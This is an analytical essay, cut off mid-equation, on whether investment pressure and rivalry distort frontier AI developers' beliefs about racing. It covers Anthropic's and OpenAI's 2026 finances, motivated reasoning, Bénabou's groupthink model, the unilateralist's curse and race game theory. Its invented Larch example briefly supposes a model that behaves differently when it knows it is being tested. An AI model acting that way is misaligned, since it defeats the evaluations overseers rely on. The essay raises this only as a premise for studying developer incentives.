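# Whether competition for investment distorts AI developers' judgement about racing

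## The race, the money behind it and what distorted judgement would mean

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train artificial intelligence (AI) systems at or near the most capable level of the day. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI lead the field in the United States. Much of the work aims at artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

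Some leaders of these companies also think AI could end in disaster. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anthropic's prospectus lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the hazards for investors. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day, according to *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, by Connor Martin, a national security specialist, for the Council on Foreign Relations. Two months later Anthropic raised more money in its first sale of shares than any company before it, and it has promised to spend several times that sum, mostly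 on computing power for more AI.

Several explanations can reconcile the warnings with the spending, and only some of them involve anybody making a mistake. Here, racing means choosing speed over caution to reach more advanced AI before rivals. A company that grows quickly without giving up any caution is not racing, however much it spends. Investment pressure is the push towards speed that comes from needing capital, holding it or having promised returns on it.

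### The money in late 2026

Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, as Mills (2026) notes in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*. Mills adds that frontier developers will have to earn a profit on that investment, which requires outpacing their competitors. Martin cites a forecast that AI capital spending could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027.

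Anthropic and OpenAI carry much of this on their own accounts. The figures below cover July to September 2026, except for the valuations and new capital, which date from October and November. Anthropic's quarterly figures come from its filing with the US securities regulator, as summarised in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's come from what the company told its investors, as reported in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* and Landymore (2026), *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. Anthropic's valuation comes from Oreskovic (2026), *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, and its proceeds from its own announcement (Anthropic, 2026). Ehsan (2026), *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, covers OpenAI's funding round.

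| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, third quarter | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $567 million | over $10.9 billion |
| Valuation | $1.5 trillion (public) | $1.25 trillion (private) |
| New capital, before fees | about $118 billion | about $11 billion |

The two companies use different accounting methods, so the gap between their losses is only a rough guide. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes (loans that the lender may exchange for shares), which had risen in value. The operating figures are a better measure of the business. Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and then made an operating loss mainly because it was buying computing power at short notice and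 high prices.

Anthropic's spending commitments far exceed its present income. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that by November 10 the company had signed purchase and lease obligations of $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30. That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), written when the total was slightly lower. Four quarters at the third quarter's pace would bring in $68 billion, a little less than the first year's obligations. Revenue will probably grow, and Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit even before it sold shares, but its commitments still assume that it will become a much bigger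 company.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. OpenAI is still private and now expects to list in 2027, as Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*.

Both companies were raising money in an uneasy market. AI shares fell in the week after Amodei's essay. HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that they fell sharply again on October 30, after a week in which investors questioned whether spending on data centres and chips would pay. Anthropic's share price has swung widely since its listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) records that the shares sold at $83, stood near $82 in late November and passed $110 on December 1. The company was worth $1.5 trillion at $83 a share, so the last rise added roughly $500 billion to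 its value in a week.

### How investors' money becomes pressure for speed

A company that spends more than it earns has to keep going back to investors, and OpenAI's autumn round shows how exposed that leaves it. OpenAI first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion but settled for $1.25 trillion, and it lowered its fundraising target from about $30 billion to $20 billion. By early November, after some investors reduced their allocations, it had secured about $11 billion, roughly what it lost from operations in a single quarter. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) describes the round as a bridge to the company's stock market listing, when it would have to appeal to investors again. An executive who is trying to raise money has an obvious reason not to announce in the same month that the next model will be six months late.

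Computing contracts create pressure more slowly, and do so even when investors are calm. Anthropic must pay for its data centres whether or not it has a new model to sell, while its customers can leave at any time. Kahn (2026) stresses this mismatch in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Signing long contracts is sensible business because they are cheaper per unit than the short-notice capacity that pushed Anthropic into loss, but each one makes a pause more expensive. Competition adds to that cost. Anthropic told investors that price reductions and discounts had taken about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Several of the firms that stand to sell it chips and computing power are now also shareholders. Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Broadcom and three others bought $26 billion of its stock alongside the public sale.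 The stock carries almost no voting rights, so these firms cannot order Anthropic to expand, but some of them would profit as both suppliers and shareholders if it did.

Founders and employees also own shares. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a gift worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). That implies a combined holding of about $140 billion, of which they would keep $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. The pledge weakens the motive of personal enrichment. It does less to weaken the motive to keep the share price up, because the value of the gift also depends on that price, and a founder who cares about the charities would not want them to receive less.

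The market revises its expectations of a public company every trading day. Mills writes that Anthropic and OpenAI face pressure to keep offering better models to justify their valuations. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months before, and that its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its internal projections. Anthropic's directors have somewhat more room than most, since Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people the company's conduct affects. But a low share price makes raising more capital more expensive for any company, whatever its charter says.

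All of this gives executives reasons to *act* fast. Whether it also changes what they believe is a separate question, and people who argue about the AI race often fail to distinguish the two.

### Three explanations of a reckless race

Take an imaginary frontier developer called Larch. It has finished a new model, and its safety staff want six months to look into signs that the model behaves differently when it knows it is under test. One rival of equal size faces the same choice. If one company releases now while the other waits, it takes $10 billion of business from the one that waits. That is a first-mover prize, the extra value that goes to whoever gets there first. If both release, or both wait, neither takes anything from the other. Each hasty release also adds some chance of a shared hazard, a catastrophe that would harm every developer, whoever caused it and whether or not they took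 part in the race. Larch puts its own loss in that event at $300 billion. (Nobody can price a real catastrophe this way. The numbers are there to show which belief drives the decision.)

Suppose Larch's leaders think, correctly, that a hasty release adds 2 percentage points of risk, which costs Larch $6 billion on average. Whatever the rival does, releasing is worth $10 billion more in business to Larch than waiting, because it either wins the rival's customers or avoids losing its own. Releasing therefore leaves Larch $4 billion ahead, so it releases. The rival does the same sum and releases too. Neither gains any business, and each now carries 4 points of risk, an expected loss of $12 billion that both would have avoided by waiting. The rest of the world, whose losses neither company counts, does worse still. This is an incentive problem, in which a developer judges its situation correctly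 but its best move is bad for everyone together. Martin has this structure in mind when comparing the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory, in which neither side dares to hold back without assurance about the other.

Suppose instead that, with no money at stake, the same leaders would read the test evidence as showing 4 points of risk rather than 2. The expected cost of releasing is then $12 billion, more than the $10 billion Larch stands to gain, so Larch ought to wait even if its rival does not. But with a funding round closing next month, the leaders ask for a second opinion on the worrying tests and accept the reassuring ones without one. They sincerely settle on 2 points and release. This is belief distortion, a shift in a developer's estimate of risks, benefits or rivals caused by what it would gain if the estimate were true. The main cause that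 critics propose is motivated reasoning, or weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants. It can also affect beliefs about rivals. Larch could estimate the danger correctly but persuade itself that the rival will certainly release, or that the rival is far more careless than it is.

In the last version, nobody at Larch has changed their mind. Years ago, a dozen people thought about founding such a company, and their honest estimates of the risk ran from under 1 point to nearly 10. With $10 billion to win and $300 billion to lose, haste is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 3.3 points. Those who thought the risk was higher took other jobs, or failed to persuade investors to back a company that might stop at any moment. The founder who thought it was 2 points got the money, and employees who later came round to 4 resigned. This is a selection effect, in which the people most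 optimistic about racing are the ones who enter, get funded and stay. Larch's board will sound as confident as in the distorted case, even though money has changed nobody's opinion.

The example also shows how little a company's public statements can reveal. If Larch believed in 2 points of risk, it would sign an enforceable agreement under which both companies wait, because it would lose no business and the danger would be removed. It would sign whether the 2 points were accurate, distorted or the product of selection. So when rival chief executives call for a joint slowdown, as they did in September 2026, they may be judging the risk accurately but be kept from slowing down alone by competition, or their estimates may have fallen far enough to keep them from doing so. Their appeal is some evidence that they do not regard the danger as negligible, but it does not show which of the three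 explanations is right, and in a real company all three could apply at once.

### Why distortion needs a benchmark

Larch's undistorted estimate of 4 points was an assumption of the example, and there is no such figure for real companies. A judgement is distorted if it differs from what the same people would have concluded from the same evidence with nothing to gain, but nobody can observe what they would have concluded.

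The outcome of a single release cannot establish whether competition distorted developers' judgement. If the true risk of catastrophe is 2 percent and the catastrophe happens, the people who estimated 2 percent were right about the odds and very unlucky. Incentives to race can lead to catastrophe even when everyone judges the risk accurately. And if leaders talk themselves down from a true risk of 4 percent to 2 percent, a single release will still avoid catastrophe 96 times in 100.

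A financial interest does not prove distortion either. Anthropic's founders had about $140 billion at stake in its success at the offering price, which is a motive. But people who expected AI to matter enormously were always the most likely to start AI companies, and in that case the belief came before the money. Amodei's frightening estimate of the danger does not show that his judgement is undistorted, because someone can be candid about the risk from AI in general and still overrate how much their own company reduces it.

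OpenAI's postponed listing is a small example of how hard it is to tell whether money has distorted a developer's judgement. In June 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year and spoke of the work that safety and alignment would require (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Both reasons may be real, and the wish for a higher valuation may also have made the safety reason easier for Altman to believe. An outsider cannot tell from the two reports whether it did, and Altman may not be able to tell either.

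Asking people with no financial stake is an imperfect check on developers' judgement, because outsiders also differ from insiders in other ways. They have usually not seen the unreleased models or internal test results, and many became critics because they were already worried. Some outsiders are not fully disinterested either. Mills reports distrust of independent safety evaluators because of their ties to the industry and a shared pool of investors and funders. If a chief executive and an outside critic disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but money may not be the reason.

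In principle, researchers could make better comparisons by following the same people as their stakes rise or fall, or by giving experimental subjects identical documents and paying only some of them to reach a particular answer. Once the outcomes of forecasts are known, researchers could also check whether the errors tend to favour the forecaster's interests. No one can run such a test on a chief executive's estimate of the risk of human extinction, so the case for or against distortion at frontier developers has to rest on indirect evidence.

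People interpret that evidence in three ways. Some think money and rivalry bias developers' beliefs, so that they underrate the danger or overrate the need to be first. Others hold that developers see their situation accurately and race because a company that stopped alone would lose its place without making anyone much safer. Defenders of the companies go further and argue that building frontier AI is right, because a careful developer among the leaders does more good than one that stands aside.

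## The view that money and rivalry bias what developers believe

Some critics of the AI companies argue that money, or the fear of losing to a rival, has changed executives' views of how dangerous AI is. But most of their evidence is about what executives do rather than what they believe.

### What the critics claim

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, comes closest to a claim about belief. Karpf, a scholar of political communication who often analyses tech executives' manifestos, was replying to Amodei's essay on pacing. Karpf accepts that Amodei means what he writes, but argues that good intentions "are easily warped in utterly predictable ways". If someone's intentions warp while they stay sincere, their judgement has presumably shifted. Most of Karpf's evidence, though, is about priorities. Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and he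 is "not worried enough to delay going public". An executive could estimate the danger correctly and still list the shares, out of ambition or because the capital seemed likely to improve safety more than a delay would. Karpf also doubts the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside each company. If they earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn, Karpf expects them to end up applying for jobs there, which would give them a stake in the company too.

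Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told the New York Times that year that the company was "recklessly racing to be there first", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to 'human extinction'*. In September 2026 he told Mills that people who work on scaling AI "are doing something wrong". Both remarks judge conduct. Kokotajlo also described constant "conflicted feelings" inside the companies, where staff ask whether they should stop and whether they are the good guys. People who had fully talked themselves out of worrying would not keep asking, so this is evidence against complete denial. It is still consistent with a milder bias, in which staff keep discussing these questions but always decide to carry on for now.

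Kokotajlo was also one of thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that the public cannot rely on all of them to disclose what they know about their systems' risks. This complaint is about secrecy, which does not require the companies to have misjudged anything, because a company has to know about a risk to conceal it.

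An essay from Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics teaching project at the University of Texas, mainly explains developers' behaviour by saying that incentives sometimes "overwhelm moral constraints". It mentions self-serving bias, the tendency to find whatever benefits oneself reasonable or fair, only in a link to a video. Its most memorable example is a senior employee at an AI start-up who put the chance that AI would end life as we know it at 50%, and explained that in the meantime he got to have a nice house and car. Money had not lowered his estimate, so the example doesn't show bias. The essay quotes the journalist Andrew Marantz, who suggested greed, ambition or "subtle denialism" as reasons for such a trade, and only denialism is a matter of belief. The essay declines to judge whether rapid development is right. It also said, in early 2025, that most of the companies had stopped expressing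 concern about AI's dangers. By September 2026 several chief executives were expressing it again while their companies spent more than ever, so neither public concern nor public silence is a good guide to what developers privately believe.

The critics assert that bias exists but say little about how it would work. Psychologists and economists have described several mechanisms that could produce it.

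### How a wish affects the weighing of evidence

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". Someone who wants a conclusion tries to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and reaches the conclusion only if the case holds up. The wish influences which memories come to mind, which statistical rules seem to apply, and how hard the person looks for flaws. Each step looks reasonable, so the person does not feel they are cheating.

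Kunda describes an experiment in which the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper had supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one concluding that the penalty deters crime and the other that it does not. People criticised the study they disliked for its small sample or missing controls, were less critical of the one they liked, and ended up further apart than they started. But right after reading a single study, before the experimenters supplied a list of criticisms, people on both sides moved towards its conclusion. Kunda infers that people refute unwelcome evidence when they can and otherwise accept it.

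Frontier developers employ many people who are good at refuting claims. When a model behaves differently under test, the cause may be deception, a quirk of the test or noise, and a competent researcher can make a reasonable case for any of these. Larch's leaders, in the earlier example, asked for a second opinion only on the worrying tests. Wishful thinking would distort judgement much less on a question with clearer evidence, such as what a data centre costs.

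Amodei's public estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that humanity will be destroyed is difficult to reconcile with this view, because it does not look like wishful thinking. But Kunda suggests that wishes may affect how likely a figure such as "60%" feels, even if the figure itself stays the same. In a study by Arrowood and Ross, people who had worked hard to prepare for a test rated themselves likelier to have to take it, on a six-point scale, than less prepared people did. Yet the two groups gave similar percentage chances for people in their position in general. An executive could likewise keep a frightening estimate but come to treat it as a reason to build carefully, when without a stake in the outcome they would have seen it as a reason to stop. Whether any particular executive has done this is speculation.

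Training does not reliably protect against motivated reasoning. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the Yale scholar Dan Kahan points out that some studies have found expert scientists are at times prone to it. Having to justify a judgement to others often helps, but the timing matters. In experiments by Philip Tetlock that Kunda reports, people reasoned more carefully if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to defend their views. Learning this afterwards, just before they gave their answer, had no effect. A safety review that starts after executives have read the test results and formed a view may therefore come too late to change how they interpret them.

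Most of these experiments put people's health, self-image or politics at stake, but Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, cites a study by Guy Mayraz that involved money. Mayraz assigned people to be buyers or sellers at some future price and paid them for predicting that price accurately. Their predictions still varied with what they stood to gain from a high or a low price. Because Mayraz had assigned the roles, prior opinions could not easily explain the pattern. Bénabou also reports that people who packaged mortgages for a living were more likely than comparable professionals to buy houses for themselves at the peak of the 2000s bubble. They were risking their own money, which is hard to explain unless they believed in the boom.

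### How denial spreads between colleagues

A single executive who fools himself might be corrected by the people around him. Bénabou's economic model describes when colleagues will instead join in. The members of a group work on a joint project, and each one's eventual payoff is

payoff = θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

where θ is the value of the project and α is the share of a person's fate that depends on their own effort. Everyone receives the same news about θ. People also feel their prospects in advance, as hope or dread, so each has a reason to ignore bad news even though it will lead to worse decisions.

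In an invented example, α is 0.2, the project is worth +10 if the news is good and −10 if it is bad, and the news is bad. An engineer who accepts the news and stops work expects 0 if her colleagues also stop. If they carry on, she expects −10 × 0.8, or −8, and can do nothing about it. If she persuades herself that the news was good, she expects +10. Denial therefore improves her outlook by 10 points when her colleagues are realists and by 18 when they are in denial. The downside of denial is the same in both cases, her own effort and the 2 points of harm it does her, so denial becomes more tempting as more of her colleagues are in denial.

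The effect reverses if her colleagues' mistake benefits her. Suppose bad news means only that the project is dull, worth +2 rather than −10. If her colleagues keep working regardless, she now gets +1.6 when she accepts the truth. Her gain from denial falls from 10 to 8.4, which makes realism easier. Bénabou calls the contagious case "Mutually Assured Delusion". Denial spreads when it harms the people who accept the truth, even without bullying or an urge to conform. If people's outcomes depend closely enough on one another, two groups with identical evidence can settle into opposite views of it.

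Bénabou was writing about firms and markets in general, but the AI race seems to meet the condition. An AI catastrophe would harm everyone, so when one company ignores the danger, the truth becomes more painful for the others to accept. If Larch's leaders are sure that their rival will release its model whatever happens, accepting the bad news means accepting a disaster they cannot prevent. The model also implies that beliefs spread from managers to staff, because managers' mistakes hurt staff more than staff's mistakes hurt managers. An employee with no shares could therefore become as optimistic as a chief executive who has billions.

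Dissent is the natural remedy for biased beliefs, but Bénabou explains why organisations find it hard to keep. Everyone can see the value of protecting people who might bring bad news, but once the news arrives, everyone may prefer to ignore them. The employees who signed the 2024 letter complained that confidentiality agreements barred them from voicing concerns to anyone except their companies, and some said they feared retaliation. If such fears also keep people quiet inside a company, secrecy affects what its leaders believe as well as what the public learns.

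Bénabou extends the argument to investors, and names start-ups among the markets where it applies. Once the signals have turned bad, each investor who keeps buying makes the eventual crash deeper. Admitting the truth would then mean facing a larger loss, so someone who already holds a large position may prefer to keep believing in the investment. Such an investor is wrong about profits and may have no view about human extinction. These delusions could still add to the pressure on developers to move fast, without distorting any developer's own judgement.

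### Race talk and the picture of the rival

Rivalry could also distort beliefs about the competition. In an early paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined how talk of a race might encourage developers to cut corners on safety and might raise the risk of conflict. They accepted that the talk also reflected real competition, for instance over a limited pool of researchers. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) separates whether people are racing from whether racing serves their interests. Grace compares the race to one between enemy cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates, when each city ought to wonder what is inside. Grace adds that people who take a rival's commitment to the race for granted stop trying to change it.

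China is the rival that Americans invoke most often. In May 2026, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, described how companies had used the Chinese threat to argue for government contracts and lighter regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that matching it would take billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. If so, it shows a motive to exaggerate, but not that Altman believed what he said. Such a pitch distorts belief when the speaker or the rest of the industry starts to accept it as true, and Transformer reports that many influential people in Silicon Valley and Washington now treat the race with China as fact.

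The same article disputes that fact. China's main plan for AI does not mention AGI, its latest five-year plan mentions only exploring paths to it, and its government has not pooled the country's computing power to try to build it. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of the literature, also cites critics who think the story exaggerates China's capabilities and promotes the commercial interests of technology firms and defence contractors. None of this shows that American developers are wrong to feel pursued. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and a company can be close behind whatever its government plans. The evidence that Americans misread Beijing's aims is stronger than the evidence that they misjudge the distance between the companies.

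Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gained a financial stake in his belief about the race after he had formed it. In 2024 he published a widely read essay arguing that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI. Soon afterwards he launched a hedge fund, which now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund did not create his belief, but it now gives him a financial reason not to change his mind.

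Fear of a rival can mislead people who have no money at stake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormous explosion. Rotblat decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, and this set off Britain's atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

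### Why the people in front are too optimistic

Bostrom and his co-authors use that story to illustrate what they call the unilateralist's curse, a problem that would arise even if nobody were biased, selfish or afraid. When any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic member effectively decides for the group, and that member has probably overestimated the step's value.

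Suppose that racing is truly worth −10 to the world, in whatever units one likes. Ten developers who care only about the common good each make an independent estimate. The estimates scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 20, and each developer is as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful. A developer races if its estimate is above zero. Zero lies half a standard deviation above the truth, and in a normal distribution about 31% of estimates fall beyond that point. In general, if each of N developers has a probability p of a positive estimate, the chance that at least one of them races is

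1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 31% and N at 10, that comes to about 97.5%, so the race is almost certain to start, even though racing does harm and the ten estimates are right on average. Typically, about three of the ten developers will race. Their estimates average about +13, which is 23 points too high, and these are the estimates the public will hear defended.

Investors make this worse by selecting for optimism. Suppose a hundred people with equally honest estimates of the value of racing want to found an AI company, and investors fund the ten most optimistic. Those ten will estimate the value at about +25 on average, and the lowest estimate among them will typically be about +16. All ten therefore race, compared with about three without this selection. The investors have changed who runs the companies without changing anyone's beliefs. The true effect is probably weaker than in this example,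 because real investors choose founders for their optimism about profits, which need not go with optimism about safety. The effect is stronger if people who lose faith in racing resign.

The 97.5% figure assumes that the ten developers make independent errors. Real developers read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten made exactly the same error, the chance that anyone raced would fall to 31%. The chance in the actual AI industry is presumably between those figures.

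A careful developer can correct for the curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the parallel case of an auction, where the winner has bid more than anyone else thought the item was worth and may well have overpaid. Sensible bidders therefore bid below their own estimate. A developer can likewise ask what racing would be worth, assuming everyone else has considered it and declined. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, in their standard case, a lone actor should go ahead on any positive estimate, but one of four such actors should go ahead only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. If the ten developers in the example likewise raced only on an estimate above +20, the chance of a race would drop from 97.5% to about 50%.

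If investors pick one founder out of a hundred for being optimistic, that founder may be entirely honest but should still suspect that the other ninety-nine knew something they didn't. Selection leads to a fault of judgement when the founder doesn't adjust for this and so is overconfident. A founder with a fortune at stake has little wish to adjust.

### The charge turned round

People who warn about AI also earn a living from their views. The head of a charity that campaigns against the race would probably lose donors, friends and standing by announcing that the danger was small. Kahan warns in Discover against seeing motivated reasoning only in those who disagree with us. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a defence of acting alone, opens with the remark that people cite the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and his co-authors acknowledge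 that the opposite problem also exists. Where one member of a group can block everybody, as in the United Nations Security Council, the most pessimistic estimate decides, and good projects are blocked.

The possible bias is larger on the optimists' side and has more effect. Anthropic's co-founders would keep about $4 billion each on average even after the gifts they have pledged, and no campaigner's salary comes near that. Some safety researchers could earn more by joining the companies they criticise, so money gives them a reason to be less critical. Critics cannot stop any developer from racing at present, so the optimists' errors influence what happens more. These differences do not show that either side's beliefs are wrong, and many people on both sides held their views before there was much money in them. Financial ties also do not always match the side someone takes. Transformer, which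 is very critical of race talk, discloses that its main funder once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

A more serious difficulty is that motives can explain any belief. Amodei calls the danger large, so critics can accuse him of advertising how powerful his product is, but if he called it small, they could accuse him of protecting sales. When he proposes rules for the whole industry, Karpf objects that every proposal benefits Anthropic. Each suspicion may be correct, but Amodei's statements are not evidence for it if it would have explained the opposite statements equally well.

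In the 1970s, critics of research on motivated reasoning pointed out that people might reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions seemed likelier given what they already believed. An AI founder who always expected the technology to go well could make the same reply. Kunda answered the critics with an experiment in which people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. That difference alone doesn't show bias, since heavy consumers may have had reasons to think caffeine safe. But heavy consumers were less convinced only when they had something serious to lose. Men, who presumably held the same background beliefs, showed no such pattern, and neither did women when the article described the risk as mild.

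### What bias would look like from outside

If money distorts belief at AI companies, the same person's estimate of the danger should fall after they receive shares and rise after they sell them, even without new evidence. The other explanations do not predict this. If developers race only because of their incentives, a change in the stakes would alter what they do but not what they believe. If the cause is purely selection, optimists and pessimists would already differ when they were hired, and their estimates would not change with their shareholding. If the companies are right, their estimates should change only when the evidence does.

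A company's internal records could also show whether it rechecks alarming test results more often than reassuring ones. This alone would not show that money biases its judgement, because an honest optimist would also be surprised by bad results and have good reason to rerun the tests. It would suggest bias if the same team's checking became more lopsided as a funding round approached.

An enforceable agreement to slow down would be another test. Larch would sign one whether or not it had underrated the danger, as long as it trusted inspectors to catch cheating. But leaders who have persuaded themselves that their rivals are reckless would keep finding reasons to expect cheating, even after the inspectors had satisfied neutral experts.

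## The view that racing is a sound response to bad incentives

Economists can model a reckless AI race in which no company holds a false belief. The developers in these models know the odds of disaster and race anyway, as the imaginary company Larch did when it judged the risk correctly. If real developers are in that position, persuading executives to worry more would change little, and someone would have to change the incentives instead.

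### Two companies that both race and both lose

Suppose two companies are deciding whether to race to AGI. The winner earns a prize of 100 if there is no catastrophe. If there is a catastrophe, each company loses 300, whether or not it raced. If neither races, there is no prize and no risk of catastrophe. If one company races, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. If both race, the chance is 25%, and each is equally likely to win. Both companies know all these numbers.

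A company that races alone expects 80 from the prize and −60 from catastrophe, or +20 overall. If both race, each expects 37.5 from the prize (half of 75% of 100) and −75 from catastrophe, or −37.5 overall. A company that holds back while its rival races expects nothing from the prize and −60 from the 20% chance of catastrophe.

| The company's expected payoff | Rival races | Rival holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
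| Company races | −37.5 | +20 |
| Company holds back | −60 | 0 |

Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. It yields −37.5 instead of −60 if the rival races, and +20 instead of 0 if the rival doesn't. So both companies race and each expects to lose 37.5, although both would have had 0 if neither had raced.

The company races because holding back would not protect it. It expects to lose 75 to catastrophe if it races, but it would lose 60 of that anyway. Racing adds only 5 points of risk, an expected loss of 15, and gives the company a share of the prize worth 37.5. The company's decision therefore depends on how much danger it adds, and it may still race when the total danger is very large. With these stakes, a second company gains by joining as long as it raises the risk from 20% to no more than about 31%.

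The game changes if catastrophe costs more. If the cost is between 400 and 750, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, so each company would hold back if it were sure the other would too, but it would still race against a rival that races. Above 750, neither company would race in any circumstances. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the usual name for the situation. The name matters in practice because companies in a prisoner's dilemma need an enforceable agreement, whereas at a cost between 400 and 750 they only need good reason to trust each other.

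The 300 covers only the company's own losses. An executive who also counted everyone else's might put the loss from a catastrophe at 30,000. Joining the race would then make sense only if it added less than about 0.13 percentage points to the risk. So the fact that rivals are racing is not enough for public-spirited leaders to justify joining them. They also have to believe that their own company adds almost nothing to the danger, or reduces it.

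### More rivals, less safety

The formal study of AI races largely starts with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing.

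Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one of *n* teams trims its safety by a sliver, its chance of winning rises by that sliver divided by μ, and winning instead of losing to a successful rival is worth *s* × *e*. The price is a slightly greater chance of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in *n*. Teams stop trimming when the two sides balance:

s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

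If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger.

These teams choose their safety level once, and none of them can decline to build AI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines whether firms would keep racing for something they expected to be bad for them, which is closer to the question real companies face. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and each puts a larger share into speed as more firms enter. Beyond a critical number of firms, AGI becomes so dangerous that even achieving it has a negative expected value, but the firms still race for it.

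In the two-company game, the winner's expected gain from the prize (75) equals its expected loss from catastrophe (75), so winning is worth nothing on balance. If a third company joins and raises the risk to 30%, winning is worth 70 − 90, or −20. The third company still joins, because it expects −66.7 if it does and −75 if it stays out. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that since a catastrophe would hit the firms whether they raced or not, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

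In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms can afford safety work as well as speed, but more dangerous if there are more. An investor who funds a frontier developer could therefore be reducing or increasing the risk, depending on how many firms are competing.

### Whether a bigger catastrophe deters anyone

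Most people would expect a race to slow down as the possible disaster gets worse. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Two players are ready to deploy AGI, and the first to do so takes everything. If the AGI is safe with probability π and worth *V*, deployment costs *I*, and a catastrophe costs each player *D*, then

payoff from leading = π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

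payoff from following = −(1 − π) × D

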